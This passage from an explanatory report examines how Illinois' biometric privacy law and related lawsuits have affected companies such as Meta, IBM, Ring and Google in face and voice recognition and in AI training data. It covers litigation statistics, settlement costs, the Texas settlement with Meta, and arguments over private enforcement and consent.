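- It can ask people for consent and leave out the data of anyone who refuses.
- It can switch to other data, such as recordings it has paid for.

Only the last two and filtering the training data change what a model learns. A change that follows a lawsuit may also have another cause. GitHub added Copilot's filter for matching code months before the programmers sued.

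### Facebook deletes a billion faceprints

In November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the $650 million settlement, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end face recognition on Facebook and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. This went far beyond the settlement, which covered only Illinois users and let Facebook keep the faceprints of those who gave new consent.

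In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Meta's head of AI, Pesenti (2021), cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators as reasons for shutting down Facebook's face recognition system. Pesenti did not mention the lawsuits, but a company that expects more claims has good reason not to. Meta faced other pressures too. Los Angeles Times' *Facebook to shut down facial recognition system and delete data* (2021) mentions concern about misuse by governments and police. The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition, will delete templates* notes that Meta had announced its new name the month before, while the press was reporting on leaked documents about harm to its users.

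The Illinois suit probably contributed to the worldwide closure, because it showed that each faceprint stored without consent could cost at least $1,000. But Meta could have removed most of that risk by deleting only the faceprints of people in Illinois, which suggests that public opinion mattered too.

The closure also had a cost. Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind people could no longer name the friends in a picture.

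Meta deleted stored faceprints, but this did not in itself change how it trained models. Pesenti said the company would keep working on face recognition and did not promise to delete the models that had produced the faceprints. According to Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*, the company has since introduced face recognition to catch scams and to help people recover their accounts.

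IBM's exit from general-purpose face recognition is even harder to attribute to a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a June 2020 letter that IBM no longer sold the technology, and objected to its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Illinois residents had sued IBM over Diversity in Faces earlier that year. But the letter came two weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd, during nationwide protests against police racism, which seem more likely to have prompted the decision.

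### Features that people in Illinois can't use

The link to the law is much clearer when a company withholds a feature from particular places. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, offers a feature that recognises visitors and tells the owner who they are. According to Ring's help page *Familiar Faces*, the feature is unavailable in some places "due to specific legislation". Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* lists a similar restriction for Nest cameras, and the camera maker Wyze cites legal restrictions on biometric data.

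The table also includes examples from *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (Yew and Xiang, 2022) and from an interview with the marketing professor Anja Lambrecht in Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*.

| Product | What it does | Where the company withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring cameras | Recognise visitors | Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) and Quebec |
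| Google Nest cameras | Recognise visitors | Illinois |
| Wyze cameras | Recognise visitors | Illinois, with limits in California and some other states |
| Google Arts & Culture | Selfie feature | Illinois, in 2018 |
| Sony Aibo | Robot dog | Illinois |
| Facebook and Instagram | Some avatars and filters | Illinois |

Whether people can sue seems to matter as much as whether a state has a biometric law. Texas and Washington have such laws too, but only their attorneys general can enforce them. Ring lists Texas among the places it avoids, but not Washington. Google lists only Illinois, although Texas sued it in 2022 over Nest, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion*. The comparison is rough because the laws also differ in what they cover.

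Lambrecht argues that people lose out when a company withdraws a feature they value. This is true of the camera's owner, who might like to know who is outside, but the law mainly protects the visitor, who did not choose the camera and may not know that it can recognise faces. Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas, which EFF instead sees as a strong sign that it would not survive legal scrutiny there.

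Withholding a feature in one place does not necessarily affect training, since the company still has the recognition model and can sell it elsewhere. Ring (2025) told EFF that it does not use biometric data from Familiar Faces to train models. That would limit training, but the FTC may have had more influence than the lawsuits, since its 2023 case against Ring ended in an order to delete models. Although Ring avoided Illinois, a Virginia resident filed a proposed class action over the feature in 2026, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ring faces class-action lawsuit over allegations of automatic facial recognition data storage* (2026).

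In the voice suit against Meta, Loevy & Loevy allege that the company withheld its video-dubbing tool from people in Illinois but continued to train on voices recorded there. No court has ruled on this, but Meta plausibly had an incentive to do it. Meta can tell roughly where a user is, and anyone in Illinois can see whether the tool works there. Removing Illinois voices from hundreds of thousands of hours of audio would be much harder, and nobody outside the company could check whether it had done so.

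### Developers have kept training on user data

Some of the largest developers have meanwhile expanded their use of people's data. Meta trains its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in May 2025 it extended this to adults in the European Union, who can object. The law firm Loevy & Loevy alleges that Meta offered Europeans an opt-out only after regulators complained, and that the Illinois narrators and journalists have no such option.

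King and colleagues found that chatbot companies also mostly rely on opt-outs. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced consumer terms that let it train on new chats unless the user switched this off.

Lawsuits may have encouraged companies to state plainly in their terms that they train on user data, since this is a better defence than a vague phrase about improving services. Users learn more from the new terms, and some get a choice, but a company can adopt them without removing any messages from its training data. Developers also have their own reasons for wanting more data, so the lawsuits may have changed only how they ask for it.

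Some developers pay for training material. Loevy & Loevy say that Meta licensed the music for its music generator, MusicGen, and contrast this with its speech models. Fear of copyright suits could explain the difference, since music companies, unlike most people whose voices are online, own valuable rights and can afford to enforce them.

### Why the cases give developers little guidance

Even a developer that wants to obey the Illinois act may struggle to learn what it requires. Yew and Xiang found that most companies settle before a judge decides the technical questions. The photo company Shutterfly, for example, settled for $6.75 million before a court considered its argument that grouping similar faces is anonymous. TikTok settled before anyone tested its claim that the points it marked on faces could not identify people.

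Early rulings on training data also conflicted. In the Diversity in Faces suit against Microsoft, the court dismissed the claim under the act's ban on profiting because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Microsoft's products gave anyone access to their data. The same court let a similar claim against Amazon proceed, reasoning that the data might be so built into Amazon's product that selling the product also spread the data. Both companies later won on other grounds, so the conflict remained.

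Yew and Xiang think this approach gives too little weight to how a company obtained its data. Training a face-recognition model takes a huge number of pictures of faces, even if no customer sees them. If only the finished product matters, a developer has little reason to ask where the pictures came from.

The act could also discourage companies from blurring faces in a dataset, which is a useful precaution. The software first has to find the faces, often by locating the eyes, nose and mouth. If those points counted as a scan of face geometry, a company would need everyone's consent before hiding their faces. The Ninth Circuit's later ruling in Zellmer's case makes this less likely, because it requires that the measurements can identify someone.

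Consent rules may also favour large platforms. A company with millions of users can ask them to agree when they sign up, while a smaller competitor would have to find and pay participants. Yew and Xiang suggest investing in open datasets of diverse faces, made with consent and fair pay.

### What studies of the cases have measured

Research on BIPA mostly counts lawsuits and payments. No study appears to have measured whether the act reduced investment in AI or changed how developers train. Measuring this would be difficult because a company usually trains one model for the whole country, so researchers can't compare an Illinois model with an Ohio one.

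The most detailed figures on money come from an economist at Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry group that opposes the law in its present form. Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, reviewed 677 state and federal filings:

- About 88% concerned employers that used biometric clocks to record working hours.
- Of 121 consumer cases, courts had dismissed 57%, although some of those dismissals may have followed private settlements.
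- Eight consumer settlements came to just over $900 million in total.
- Claimants received an average of $506, with a range from $106 to $2,281 depending on the case.
- Law firms received an average of $11.5 million per case, and the settlements capped fees at 30% of the fund on average.

The share of the fund each side received is a better measure than the contrast between $506 and $11.5 million, which compares one claimant with a firm that represented perhaps a million. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received 15% and the claimants most of the rest. The $506 is also an average across cases, so a small settlement with high payments counts as much as Facebook's.

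A bigger concern is that few class members file claims. Harger cites 9% as the median claims rate given in BIPA court documents. At that rate, 91 of every 100 class members give up their legal claims and get nothing in return.

Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, examined 909 federal cases filed between January 2015 and September 2024. Of these, 52% involved fingerprints, 40% faces and 7% voices. The number of cases rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, after the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach* that people could sue over a violation without showing any further injury.

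New lawsuits under Illinois' biometric privacy law fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to a count by the law firm Duane Morris cited in TMA News' *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. Settlements fell as well, according to Legal Newsline. Such a sudden fall suggests that the cause was the August 2024 amendment, which limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans and so gave lawyers who work for a share of the money less reason to sue. Companies may also have become better at following the law.

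### How much does a settlement cost Meta?

Meta has paid three large biometric settlements. Loevy & Loevy put Meta's 2025 revenue at $200.97 billion, or about $551 million a day. The table compares each settlement with that figure.

| Settlement | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Time to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram users in Illinois | $68.5 million | 0.03% | 3 hours |
| Facebook users in Illinois | $650 million | 0.32% | 28 hours |
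| State of Texas | $1.4 billion | 0.70% | 2.5 days |
| All three | $2.12 billion | 1.05% | 3.8 days |

Meta's revenue was lower when it agreed to these deals, so each took a somewhat larger share of it, but none threatened the company. By contrast, the proposed Clearview settlement would have taken 23% of Clearview's value.

A payment can still deter a large company if it exceeds what the company gains from the practice. Facebook could do without suggesting names for people in photographs, and $650 million was probably a high price for that convenience. A speech model that supports products across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp may be worth much more, so Meta might accept a similar bill as a cost of business. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors did not require it to give up any models either.

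### What Texas won from Meta

Texas passed its biometric law in 2009 but first sued under it in February 2022, when it took Meta to court over the same tagging feature as in the Illinois case. The state alleged that for more than a decade Meta had scanned virtually every face in photographs uploaded to Facebook, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures $1.4 Billion Settlement*. It also alleged that Meta used people's responses to the suggested tags to "continuously train" its AI, as Frankfurt Kurnit reports.

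Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years, more than twice what the Illinois class had won. Texas did not have to certify a class or find people to file claims. The disadvantage is that the money goes to the state, whereas each Illinois claimant could expect at least $345.

The deal also gives Texas some continuing oversight. Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent* describes a procedure for Meta to notify the attorney general about its current and planned biometric activities. If Meta uses the procedure properly, the state could object before a product reaches millions of people. Class action lawyers rarely have that chance, because their role largely ends with the settlement.

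Public enforcement did not reveal everything, however. Texas and Meta were still arguing over whether Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, must testify when they reached a provisional settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved*. As in most class actions, the evidence was never tested at trial.

Texas also sued late, after Facebook users had sued in 2015 and three months after Meta announced the end of its face-recognition system. The state then hired two private law firms to help, so public and private enforcement were less separate here than they are usually assumed to be. The earlier class action may also have shown Texas how much such a claim could be worth.

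### Are private suits worth their costs?

The law professor Hartzog argues in *BIPA* that only private suits have seemed capable of deterring the worst uses of biometrics. State attorneys general have limited budgets and many other problems, and politicians can pressure regulators. Facebook's share price rose 2% after the FTC announced a $5 billion fine in 2019. Clearview, by contrast, cancelled its private customers' accounts in May 2020, citing the Illinois law.

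Hartzog wrote this before the Texas settlement, which shows that an attorney general can win a very large sum. But one big case does not solve the problem of limited resources, and Texas had not used its law for more than a decade before that case.

Private suits can also uncover facts that companies would not publish. The Diversity in Faces cases revealed who at Microsoft had downloaded the dataset and why, and some of that evidence helped Microsoft. Sarah Schmidt, whose firm represents investors suing Meta in another matter, writes that the voiceprint suits could make companies more accountable for AI training (BLB&G, 2026). That has not happened so far, because the voice cases have yet to reach the stage where such facts come out.

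Ash Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls BIPA, Illinois's biometric privacy law, "privacy legislation gone too far" in *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024). Johnson objects to its steep fines for minor violations and says they have driven some companies out of Illinois. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's *A Bad Match* (2021) claims that the law has produced more litigation abuse than consumer protection.

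The Illinois Supreme Court answered in *Rosenbach* that a missing consent form is "no mere 'technicality'", because people lose the right to refuse without it. That reasoning applies more strongly to training data than to most BIPA cases. An employee who scans a finger to clock in knows about the scan, but a narrator may not know that their recordings trained a speech model. For that narrator, a request for consent would have been the only chance to refuse.

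Critics are partly right about the fees, but few of these cases would exist without them. A better question is what the class gave up in return. Public Citizen objected that the Clearview settlement would have released even claims outside the lawsuit, while class members might have received nothing. Private lawyers are not the only ones who trade away claims, since Texas and Meta also released all of theirs. A class settlement at least needs a judge's approval, which can matter, as it did when the appeals court rejected the Clearview deal.

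Hartzog supports private suits but criticizes BIPA for relying on consent, which people give on screens that companies design. This may be the most important criticism for AI training. Someone who clicks "I agree" has little idea how a developer might use their face or voice in five years. Hartzog therefore wants lawmakers to keep the right to sue but also set limits that apply whatever people have agreed to. Under a consent law, a developer that loses a lawsuit can add a consent form to its sign-up page, then train on the data of everyone who agrees.
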